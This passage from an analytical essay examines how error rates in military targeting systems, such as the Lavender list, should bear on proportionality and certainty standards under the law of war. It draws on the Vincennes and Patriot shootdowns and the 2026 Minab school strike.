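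Other experts treat probability as a threshold. According to Schmitt and Schauss, a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare takes "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage to mean those that are more likely than not. On that reading, an officer could count a 90 percent chance of advantage as a full advantage and keep the limit of 15. Most of the experts who worked on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, also declined to scale civilian harm by its probability. They thought that an attacker either expects the harm and must count it in full, or is merely speculating and may ignore it. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, and they seem right to do so, because a more-likely-than-not test would disregard a 49 percent chance of killing a family.

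The adjusted limit has a serious defect of its own. With an L of 15, it stays above zero until w reaches about 94 percent, so it would allow an army to bomb a man who was standing alone and was 90 percent likely to be a civilian. No reasonable reading of the law permits that. Raising L to 100 would allow the strike even if that chance were 99 percent. Armies therefore need a minimum level of certainty about the target before they consider the bystanders. Dorsey and Moffett, in their post for the Lieber Institute, complain that states instead concentrate on proportionality, which accepts some civilian harm, when the law first requires slower work to verify the target.

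### What an average hides

The figure of 13.4 is right only for a person whose own chance of being a civilian is 10 percent, and perhaps few people on a list have exactly that chance. In the earlier invented example, 10 percent of all the people who scored above the cut-off of 80 were wrongly listed, but the share was 16 percent among those who scored between 80 and 90, as the mechanic did.

Some lists could be far more uneven. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people on a list each have a 2 percent chance of being civilians and the other 200 each have a 42 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, but the adjusted limit is 14.7 expected bystander deaths for the clear cases and 8.3 for the doubtful ones. An officer who used the average would approve a strike on a doubtful target with 12 expected bystander deaths, nearly four more than the adjusted limit for that person.

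The 200 doubtful files account for 84 of the 100 mistakes. If the army dropped all 200, it would avoid 84 percent of its mistaken strikes and give up 116 of the 900 real fighters, or 13 percent. Most commanders would want to consider that trade, but an officer who knows only that the list is 90 percent right wouldn't know it was available.

The legal rules also apply to individual attacks. Additional Protocol I protects a person whose status is in doubt, and an army can't resolve a doubt about the mechanic by saying that nine in ten of the other people on its list are fighters. That average may be a reasonable starting point if nobody knows anything else about him, but it is a poor reason to stop looking for more evidence, especially when his score is close to the cut-off.

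### How demand for targets changes the other figures

So far this section has varied the share of wrong names, the review and the number of strikes one at a time. In practice, pressure to change one can change all three. Suppose commanders want more targets than the list supplies. Officers lower the cut-off, and the same reviewers get a longer list with a larger share of mistakes and less time for each name, so they probably miss more mistakes. If the reviewers instead reject more names, they fall short of the quota, which gives their superiors a reason to lower the cut-off again.

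One of +972 Magazine's sources described such lower cut-offs, but there is no public record of how they affected review. The table below therefore illustrates the combined effect using the invented lists from the earlier example, which have 37,000 names at a cut-off of 80 and 60,000 at 70. It assumes that 100 reviewers each work 30 eight-hour days, and that the shorter reviews raise b from 0.5 to 0.7.

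| | Cut-off 80 | Cut-off 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per nomination | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Wrong share of nominations | 10% | 42.5% |
| Real members approved | 33,300 | 34,500 |
| Non-members approved | 1,850 | 17,850 |
| Wrong share of approved strikes | 5.3% | 34% |

With the lower cut-off, the system flags 1,200 more members and 16,000 more civilians, or about 13 civilians for each extra member. In every 1,000 strikes with three bystander deaths each, the number of people killed in mistaken strikes rises from about 210 to about 1,360. Most of this increase comes from the lower cut-off. If the reviewers had kept catching half of the mistakes, the share of strikes that were mistaken would still have risen to 27 percent.

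A list can also become less accurate without any change to the cut-off. If commanders strike the people with the highest scores first, the remaining names are more doubtful. In the example, 5 percent of the first 20,000 names are wrong and 16 percent of the next 17,000.

The cycle isn't inevitable. A commander can fix the cut-off and accept fewer strikes when the list runs out. Software that produces more nominations than the force can attack even makes it possible to raise the cut-off. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credited its systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, while US forces struck about 340 a day over the first 38 days. If both figures are right, commanders could have left out the more doubtful two-thirds. Neither figure shows whether they did, or whether they chose by certainty, by military value or by what an aircraft could reach that day.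 (The Lieber Institute post has 1,000 targets an hour, which would come to more than 900,000 over the same period. The daily figure is much more plausible.)

### How certain an attacker must be

The adjusted limit sets no minimum level of certainty, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for years about what that minimum should be. The drafters of Additional Protocol I left the question open. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the delegates rejected an Australian proposal to presume a person was a civilian until someone had established otherwise. They also rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. Later authorities mostly rely on reasonableness. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that soldiers may not attack someone unless it is reasonable,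 on the information they have, to believe he is a combatant. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial".

Much of the scholarly disagreement is about whether a valuable target justifies less certainty. Schmitt and Schauss think it does. In their view, an army may attack when the value of the effect it wants exceeds the harm a mistake would cause, with each weighted by its probability. An attack that would disrupt the enemy's command during a battle can therefore go ahead with a risk of misidentification that would rule out a strike on a junior fighter.

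Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that balancing of this kind would let soldiers deliberately kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. The formula would indeed permit a strike on a man with a 90 percent chance of being a civilian rather than the targeted leader, if killing that leader were worth more than nine times the harm of mistakenly killing a civilian.

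Schmitt and Schauss rule out attacks based on mere speculation, but a 10 percent chance based on real evidence is not speculation. Schmitt has elsewhere supported a stricter minimum. In a post for the Lieber Institute, he recalls that he and two colleagues proposed in 2016 that a person should count as a civilian if most of the evidence points that way, or if the officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. That minimum would rule out Haque's worst cases, and the target's value would affect only how much certainty beyond it an officer needs. Haque's objection is therefore decisive against balancing alone, but much weaker against balancing above a firm minimum.

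Haque's own minimum is reasonable belief, which means that the soldier must actually believe the person is a combatant and the evidence must support that belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on how much harm each possible mistake would cause. Haque gives extra weight to mistaken killings, because he thinks killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop somebody else from killing one. Schmitt and Schauss illustrate this with three armed men. If the men are about to attack many more people than the soldier would kill, he may shoot on a reasonable belief that they are insurgents. If they threaten about as many people as he would kill, he must be more confident, and if they pose no immediate threat, he needs the highest level of certainty.

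*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a standard based on soldiers' beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. Under the new standard, the person must be more likely than not a combatant. The article also rejects Haque's extra weight for killing, arguing that it counts the same consideration twice and should matter little anyway when soldiers owe special duties to one another.

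For a list like Lavender's, these positions lead to very different results. A man asleep at home threatens nobody at that moment. Except in rare cases, Haque would allow a planned killing of such a person only if there were conclusive reason to believe that he was a combatant. Being on a list known to be wrong one time in ten seems unlikely to provide that. Under a preponderance standard, a 90 percent chance that he was a combatant would easily be enough, and so would a 60 percent chance.

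The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarise, would vary the standard of proof with the setting. He borrows from the American law on police searches, where a more serious intrusion requires stronger evidence. He would require only reasonable suspicion to attack what looks like a regular enemy unit, a preponderance of the evidence for a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting, and something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from any battlefield. For a man at home, a standard well above 50 percent seems right whichever theory one prefers, because the attacker can usually wait, which gives analysts a chance to learn more.

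In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss points out that scholars have written a great deal about how certain a decision-maker must be, but much less about how analysts reach any level of certainty. Voss gives the example of an analyst with a blurry image who asks for electronic intelligence from the same coordinates, to see whether the emissions match a known military radar. An analyst who doubts a file can likewise seek more evidence before approving or rejecting it. But an analyst who must clear a file in 24 minutes, let alone 20 seconds, will seldom have time to do this.

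### Whether approving a known error rate means accepting the harm

When an army uses a list that it knows to be partly wrong, critics often say that it has accepted the deaths of the civilians on it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A test has told the commander that a certain share of the nominations is wrong.
2. She knows that reviewers will miss some of the wrong ones.
3. She approves so many strikes that some will almost certainly hit people who are not lawful targets.
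4. She could reduce the number of such strikes by raising the cut-off, adding reviewers or striking less, and decides that this would cost too much.
5. Anyone who knowingly goes ahead with a harmful plan, when she could have made it less harmful, accepts the remaining harm as part of the price.
6. The commander has therefore accepted about S × w × (1 + m) deaths in mistaken strikes.

Step 3 doesn't require many strikes. If each strike has a 10 percent chance of being a mistake, independently of the others, the chance of no mistakes in 50 strikes is about half of 1 percent.

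A commander who tried to escape step 1 by never testing the list would have a poor defence. Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution available to an army that picks out targets by indirect signs, because without it nobody can judge whether other precautions are worth taking. Checking a few hundred files is plainly feasible, so the duty to verify covers it.

"Accept" in this argument is weaker than "intend", and accepting a harm is not always unlawful or wrong. Commanders openly accept bystander deaths whenever they approve a strike with a casualty estimate above zero. If the argument works, deaths from mistaken nominations need the same kind of justification and approval as these bystander deaths.

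All targeting involves error, and a rule that allowed no mistakes would forbid nearly every air campaign. As Schmitt notes, the drafters of the Protocol never meant that any doubt at all should prevent an attack. Some error rates are therefore acceptable, and Wolf suggests how to tell which. An extremely high rate, if reviewers don't correct it, may make the attacks indiscriminate and so unlawful in themselves. Below that level, the question is whether a further precaution would spare enough civilians to justify the military disadvantage. In the model, halving the share of wrong targets from 20 to 10 percent would spare 400 people for every 1,000 planned strikes if the army dropped the mistaken ones. Halving it from 1 percent would spare 20. A delay that is clearly justified for an army with a high error rate may therefore not be justified for one with a low rate.

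Defenders of the software also say it should be compared with human analysts, who make mistakes too. They are right in principle. If an army will fight anyway, and its analysts working by hand would get 15 percent of targets wrong, refusing a system that gets 10 percent wrong would kill more civilians per strike. The comparison must use the error rates among approved strikes, after review in both cases.

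The number of strikes also matters. Suppose that analysts working by hand produce 200 strikes a month, 30 of them mistaken, while the software supports 1,000 strikes, 100 of them mistaken. If each strike kills its target and three bystanders, deaths in mistaken strikes rise from 120 to 400, although the error rate falls by a third. The army also kills 900 fighters instead of 170. That may shorten the war and save lives overall, but the army would still have to justify the 800 additional strikes on their own merits, not by the lower error rate.

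Past human performance is not a permanent standard. If the analysts' error rate of 15 percent was too high, 10 percent may be too high too. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes extra precautions feasible, it can raise the legal standard for the army that owns it. An army whose software saves analysts thousands of hours will find it harder to claim it had no time to check.

The reply with the deepest philosophical roots is that foreseeing a death is different from intending it. Many moral theories, and the law of war, treat aiming a bomb at civilians as much worse than aiming it at a fighter and also killing civilians nearby. This distinction fits bystanders well but the mechanic less well, because the officer who approves the strike intends to kill him. The officer doesn't intend to kill a *civilian*, which matters a great deal to whether he is a murderer. But the mechanic's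 death is the purpose of the strike, not a side effect, which is why Haque treats such killings as intentional and asks for so much certainty beforehand.

A lack of bad intentions doesn't show that somebody took care. *Against the Odds* (Helmreich and Pritchard, 2021) discusses companies with so many customers that even a tiny risk to each one is certain to injure someone. In one example, a bus company's brakes fail in very rare weather. The risk is low enough, given the cost of better brakes, that the company isn't negligent under the usual legal test. Then its researchers propose a way to replace the brakes at no cost, and the board refuses to listen. The company doesn't want anyone to be hurt, and its accident rate is the same as before, but it is plainly not taking care.

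In another of their examples, a train driver works out that he will hit fewer people overall if he naps for ten minutes on the emptiest stretch of track, because he will be more alert afterwards. Helmreich and Pritchard argue that he is negligent towards anyone he hits during the nap, even if his sums are right. An army that skips identity checks on junior militants so that its analysts can concentrate on senior ones is in a similar position. It may well make fewer mistakes in total, but it has made no effort to avoid killing the civilians in the group it doesn't check.

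Helmreich and Pritchard's own test is whether the person imposing the risk either reasonably expects to harm nobody in the case at hand or is acting to restore that expectation, as a truck driver does by braking when a pedestrian steps into the road. An army could meet a version of this test by stopping whenever a file looks doubtful, even if it knows that some mistakes will get through. The comparison is limited because Helmreich and Pritchard are writing about civilian accidents, while the law of war permits some foreseen civilian deaths. They also allow a drug company to sell a useful painkiller knowing that it will kill a very small number of patients, because the benefit to everyone else can justify the harm. Armies might prefer that comparison, but an army that used it would be admitting that, like the company, it accepts the deaths and considers them justified by the benefit.

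The remaining reply, which Mimran and Dahan made in the Israeli army's defence, is that a nomination is only a lead. If so, step 6 may describe very few deaths. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch 95 percent of the mistakes while approving every real fighter, only about 0.6 percent of strikes are mistaken. In 1,000 strikes with three bystanders each, mistaken strikes would then kill about 22 people instead of 400. This is the best of the replies, but it depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch, which the army would have to demonstrate. For only 1 percent of strikes to be mistaken, reviewers would need to catch 91 of every 100 wrong nominations, or nearly 99 with the cut-off at 70.

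## Two investigated shootdowns: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Most of what is known about error rates in targeting software comes from anonymous officers and official denials. Two older air-defence cases are far better documented, because investigators published much of what went wrong. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. In both cases a machine classified or displayed an aircraft, and a crew had minutes or seconds to decide what to do.

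These cases differ from target lists. The software applied fixed rules to radar data rather than learning from examples how to identify militants. The crews thought an attack was under way, so waiting could have led to deaths, which is seldom true when an army plans to bomb a man asleep at home. The mistakes also came to light quickly because people noticed the aircraft were missing, whereas an army may go on counting a wrongly listed man as a militant. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often a program like Lavender is wrong. They are more useful for understanding how a false label can go uncorrected when many people are able to check it, and how much the judgment of a weapon depends on the total its errors are divided by.

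### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and weapon-control system that tracks many aircraft at once and records the data on tape. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired towards the ship's helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft.

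The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, combined the tapes with the crew's testimony. The table uses Iranian time, distances from the ship in nautical miles, and altitudes from the tapes.

| Time | Distance | Altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | The radar detects the airliner, and the system numbers it 4474 |
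| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131 |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The Vincennes broadcasts its first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator announces an Iranian F-14 fighter, and one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship says it will fire at 20 miles, and headquarters tells it to warn the aircraft first |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain, William Rogers, holds his fire |
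| 10:23 | 15 | 11,400 ft | A crew member begins updating the range at every opportunity |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. All 290 people on board died.

Rogers first heard of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. For much of that time he was watching the gunboats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the second gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat centre. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

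### How an airliner became an F-14

An aircraft's transponder replies to radio queries with a code. Airliners reply in a format called Mode III, which military aircraft also use, while only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from Flight 655 between take-off and the moment the missiles hit.

The ship's identification supervisor also had a separate readout. When he selected an aircraft, the readout queried the area where the aircraft was at that moment and did not follow it afterwards. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the readout went on querying the airport area while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day greatly extended the ship's reception, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The reply was Mode II, code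 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens.

The airliner was under suspicion even before this mistake, because task force instructions were to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until something indicated otherwise. This is nearly the opposite of the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I.

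The crew's recent experience probably strengthened the suspicion. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But the ships had challenged aircraft that already worried someone, so the 150 were a poor guide to what took off from Bandar Abbas. The timetable for 3 July had ten civilian flights from the airport, on six flight numbers, while F-14s had been flying one patrol a day from there. The base rate therefore favoured an airliner, though not overwhelmingly. Iranian F-4 fighters also used the airport, and an F-14 had been on patrol from 10:30 on each of the two previous mornings, so a fighter taking off at 10:17 would not have been unusual.

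The supervisor checked the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared. Samuel Cox, director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the check failed partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was late. Somebody in the combat centre also told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged this, but nobody followed it up.

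The airliner's failure to answer warnings also counted against it. By Cox's count, the Vincennes sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the international one. The task force briefed arriving ships that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so silence there could not help distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The international warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the pilot, who was busy talking to air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to that frequency.

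### Climbing on tape, descending in memory

The tapes recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, but several people in the combat centre remembered it descending, as an attacking fighter might. The most important of them was the tactical information coordinator, who passed data between stations. He was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and worried that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, so he used every gap on the internal circuit to update them. At some point after the aircraft came within 15 miles, he began reporting that it was losing height, and he was shouting by the end.

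His own display would have shown the correct altitude, as would that of Rogers's main adviser on air defence, who passed the reports on without looking at it. The adviser later said that the people reporting were reliable and that he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not display altitude as it changed.

Fogarty's team offered several explanations. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The coordinator may also have read out the decreasing range and his listeners mistaken it for altitude, or he may have swapped the two numbers himself. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, and the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell.

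Captain Kristen Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues for a different cause, a reused track number. When the Sides reported the airliner as 4131, the system on the Vincennes adopted that number automatically and alerted nobody. Another ship then gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending more than 100 miles away. By Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing. If an operator typed in that number, his console would have displayed the A-6.

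Cox presents this version as fact, but the evidence is mixed. The Department of Defense report says that no mix-up of track numbers occurred. However, that finding concerns whether two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once, while Dotterway's argument is about 4474. The tapes also contain direct support for her argument. At 10:22 someone at a weapons console selected 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 to 450 knots. The airliner never came near that speed and was flying at about 385 knots when the missiles left the ship.

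The timing fits less well. The system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after that selection, at or before the time when Fogarty estimated that the coordinator's altitude reports went wrong. A swapped number could explain why some of the crew remembered a descent beginning around 20 miles, but it is a weaker explanation for the reports just before Rogers fired. Analysts could not extract data from the consoles that Rogers and his adviser used, so nobody can establish who was looking at which aircraft. Dotterway also had only 18 recollections and relied on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. I think the record best fits more than one cause, but the tapes are not conclusive.

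Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, compares the rival accounts. Five psychologists, working from the published investigation, told Congress in October 1988 that predictable failings of human judgment under stress had contributed to the shootdown. A medical team that had visited the ship was more doubtful. Rogers quotes its report as calling it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misperceive their displays in the same way. This objection is weaker if the crew members influenced one another. They shared a voice circuit on which one man kept announcing a descent, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached their conclusions independently.

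### What the Navy concluded

Fogarty found that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The crew believed a colleague over the system's correct data, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. The equipment was still partly to blame, because one readout did not follow its target as it moved, the system renumbered an aircraft without alerting the crew, and the largest screens did not show altitude. Crowe visited a mock-up of the combat centre and recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could find the crucial information quickly.

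Fogarty concluded that nobody in the crew had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist was harder on the air-defence adviser, whose performance he considered open to question. Crowe approved the findings and put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

Fogarty also found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly. Those rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. In practice, the exception mattered more than the requirement, because an aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer could demonstrate hostile intent without being identified.

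The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive and argued that the F-14 label was not critical either, because Rogers would have had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft the same way.

Crowe meant this as a defence of the crew, but it also suggests a problem with the rules. If he was right, an airliner climbing normally inside its assigned corridor could have been shot down even if every report to the captain had been accurate. Better software would have helped little without a change in the starting assumption or in how much evidence a captain needed. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that treated "all" aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies.

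People on the Sides had read the situation differently. According to the Department of Defense, its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because it was emitting no military radar signals and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much to a ship. Two of his crew recognised it as a regular passenger flight and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. Cox goes further and writes that Carlson himself concluded it was an airliner. Carlson did not pass this on, though it might have saved the airliner, because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave Rogers a better picture.

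In 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC's "Nightline" accused the Navy of covering up for an overeager captain and a panicked crew. Cox considers Fogarty's description of events accurate but confirms part of the criticism. The first public version of Fogarty's report left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and Crowe had wrongly told reporters that the ship was in international waters. Nobody was disciplined, and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

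### Patriot and the order to get ready

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer told him the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Mistaken identity was a much smaller danger there than in the crowded airspace where Patriot operates.

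Early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley says the Army came home with too much faith in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. He had written a paper in 1992 warning about such problems. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

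The first friendly aircraft Patriot shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. In its 2004 summary of the inquiry, the British Ministry of Defence concluded that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent towards its airfield met these criteria. Its friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, so it did not respond when the battery queried it. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and included little on spotting false alarms.

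The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole encounter and the final decision. Either way, a short delay could have helped, because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

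Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare to fire, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

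There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. As it neared the place where one should have been, it switched on its own seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. His objection is persuasive because the check depended on one officer remembering, under pressure, that an order to prepare was also an order to fire.

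In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, included it among three "regrettable" cases of fratricide and blamed weaknesses well beyond Patriot. The friend-or-foe system, Mode IV, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".

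Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the operators' training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. Inexperienced people often filled key posts. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. On this account, telling operators to be more vigilant would have left most of the problem unsolved, because nobody had told them which errors to watch for.

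### Eighteen percent or one in 20,000

American Patriot units fired at 11 supposed targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly jets. Hawley calls the resulting 18 percent fratricide rate "unacceptable". The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", but that judgment concerns its performance against missiles, not the share of its targets that were friendly.

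| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of engagements | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| Friendly jets shot down per friendly sortie | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Threatening missiles missed | 0 ÷ 9 | 0% |

The panel judged eight of the nine interceptions certain successes and the ninth a probable one. No missile aimed at an area Patriot was defending caused damage or deaths, so the system performed very well against missiles. The 18 percent instead measures how likely a Patriot launch was to be a mistake.

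The gap between 18 percent and 0.005 percent comes from the base rate. The panel counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had destroyed them all but made the same two mistakes, only about 2 percent of its shootdowns would have been wrong, even though the system and its crews were no better at recognising a friendly jet.

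For the same reason, the share of shootdowns that are mistakes is very hard to reduce. With only nine real missiles, keeping that share to 1 percent would have required Patriot to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties, the equivalent of 11 wars of this size.

The rate per sortie may be too low, because many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a Patriot battery. If only one in ten did, the rate was about 1 in 2,000. The panel preferred a larger denominator. About 60 batteries were deployed and several could observe the same flight, so it counted millions of chances for a mistake. Each of these denominators is defensible, and a spokesman could choose among them to make the same two shootdowns look alarming or negligible. None of the rates is precise, because there were only two events. The usual 95 percent interval for 2 out of 11, for example, runs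 from about 2 to 52 percent.

A pilot planning a flight wants to know the risk per sortie, while a commander deciding whether to let batteries fire on their own judgment needs to know the share of engagements that were wrong. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more missiles came after that, but Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

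American commanders stopped Patriot from firing on its own after two mistakes that killed three people, whereas the Israeli army reportedly approved Lavender despite its 10 percent error rate. The two systems' error rates are not directly comparable, because Patriot's comes from 11 launches and Lavender's from several hundred files. Commanders also gave up little by restricting Patriot, since few targets remained by then. But Patriot's mistakes endangered American and allied pilots, which probably made its error rate harder to tolerate.

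### What changed, and what happened again

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode IV, connecting air-defence systems better and giving Patriot's operators more control. The Army revised the software and tried a larger command post, since two people in a van could no longer manage the decisions. Hawley reports that when the Army tested the new arrangement, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and the test unit's training had fallen short in familiar ways.

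By 2017 Hawley saw some lasting improvement. The Army had accepted that the system can be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question a classification. But the Army had not made training much longer, and the Air Force still controlled permission to fire. Hawley had also become more pessimistic about human supervision in general. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds, and that a system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

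Mistaken identity recurred on 22 December 2024, when USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 operating from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Gettysburg had been defending the carrier group against missiles and drones from Yemen, and its crew mistook friendly jets for incoming missiles. In a report released in December 2025, Navy investigators blamed too little training with the rest of the group and the failure of others in the combat centre to object forcefully.

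The investigators also concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. That is a stricter test than the one Fogarty applied in 1988, when he asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. Rogers would probably have failed the stricter test, because the correct altitude was on a console within reach of his adviser.

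## Errors from old intelligence: the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records reportedly still listed the building as a military site, years after it had become a school. The error was apparently in the database, unlike on the Vincennes, where the computer had the right altitude but the crew believed a wrong one.

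### Why tests miss errors in the source database

Testers can most easily check the buildings a program nominates as targets in a hostile country against the army's own intelligence database, which may also supply the program's data. If the database wrongly lists a school as a naval building and the program nominates it, the testers count the nomination as correct.

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 sites. Ten are civilian sites that the program picked by misreading correct records. Another 34 were military when an analyst last looked but have since become schools, clinics or flats. Testers who compare the list with the database find only the first ten errors and report a rate of 1 percent, while the true error rate is 4.4 percent. If engineers then halve the program's own mistakes, the reported rate falls to 0.5 percent, but the true rate falls only to 3.9 percent.

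The 34 comes from a simple formula. If a fraction r of military sites passes into civilian use each year, and nobody has updated the records for t years, then

share of outdated entries = 1 − (1 − r)^t

If r is 0.5 percent, an invented figure, the share is 3.4 percent after seven years and 9.5 percent after 20. The real rate must vary a lot between sites, since a missile silo seldom becomes a school but an old barracks in a growing town might.

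The collateral damage estimate doesn't catch these errors either, because it leaves out anyone inside a building recorded as purely military. If a school with 200 pupils were recorded that way and the buildings next door were empty, even a bystander limit of zero would not stop the strike.

### How the site changed and the record did not

Outsiders can follow the history of the Minab site in satellite images, but almost everything they know about the US records comes from anonymous officials.

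The school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for families close to Iran's Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base next door, and others came from the surrounding city. The building had once belonged to the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. A Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, summarised in Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds details from a later image.

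| Date | At the site | In US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | New walls cut the building off from the base, and it gets its own entrances | The database lists a military site |
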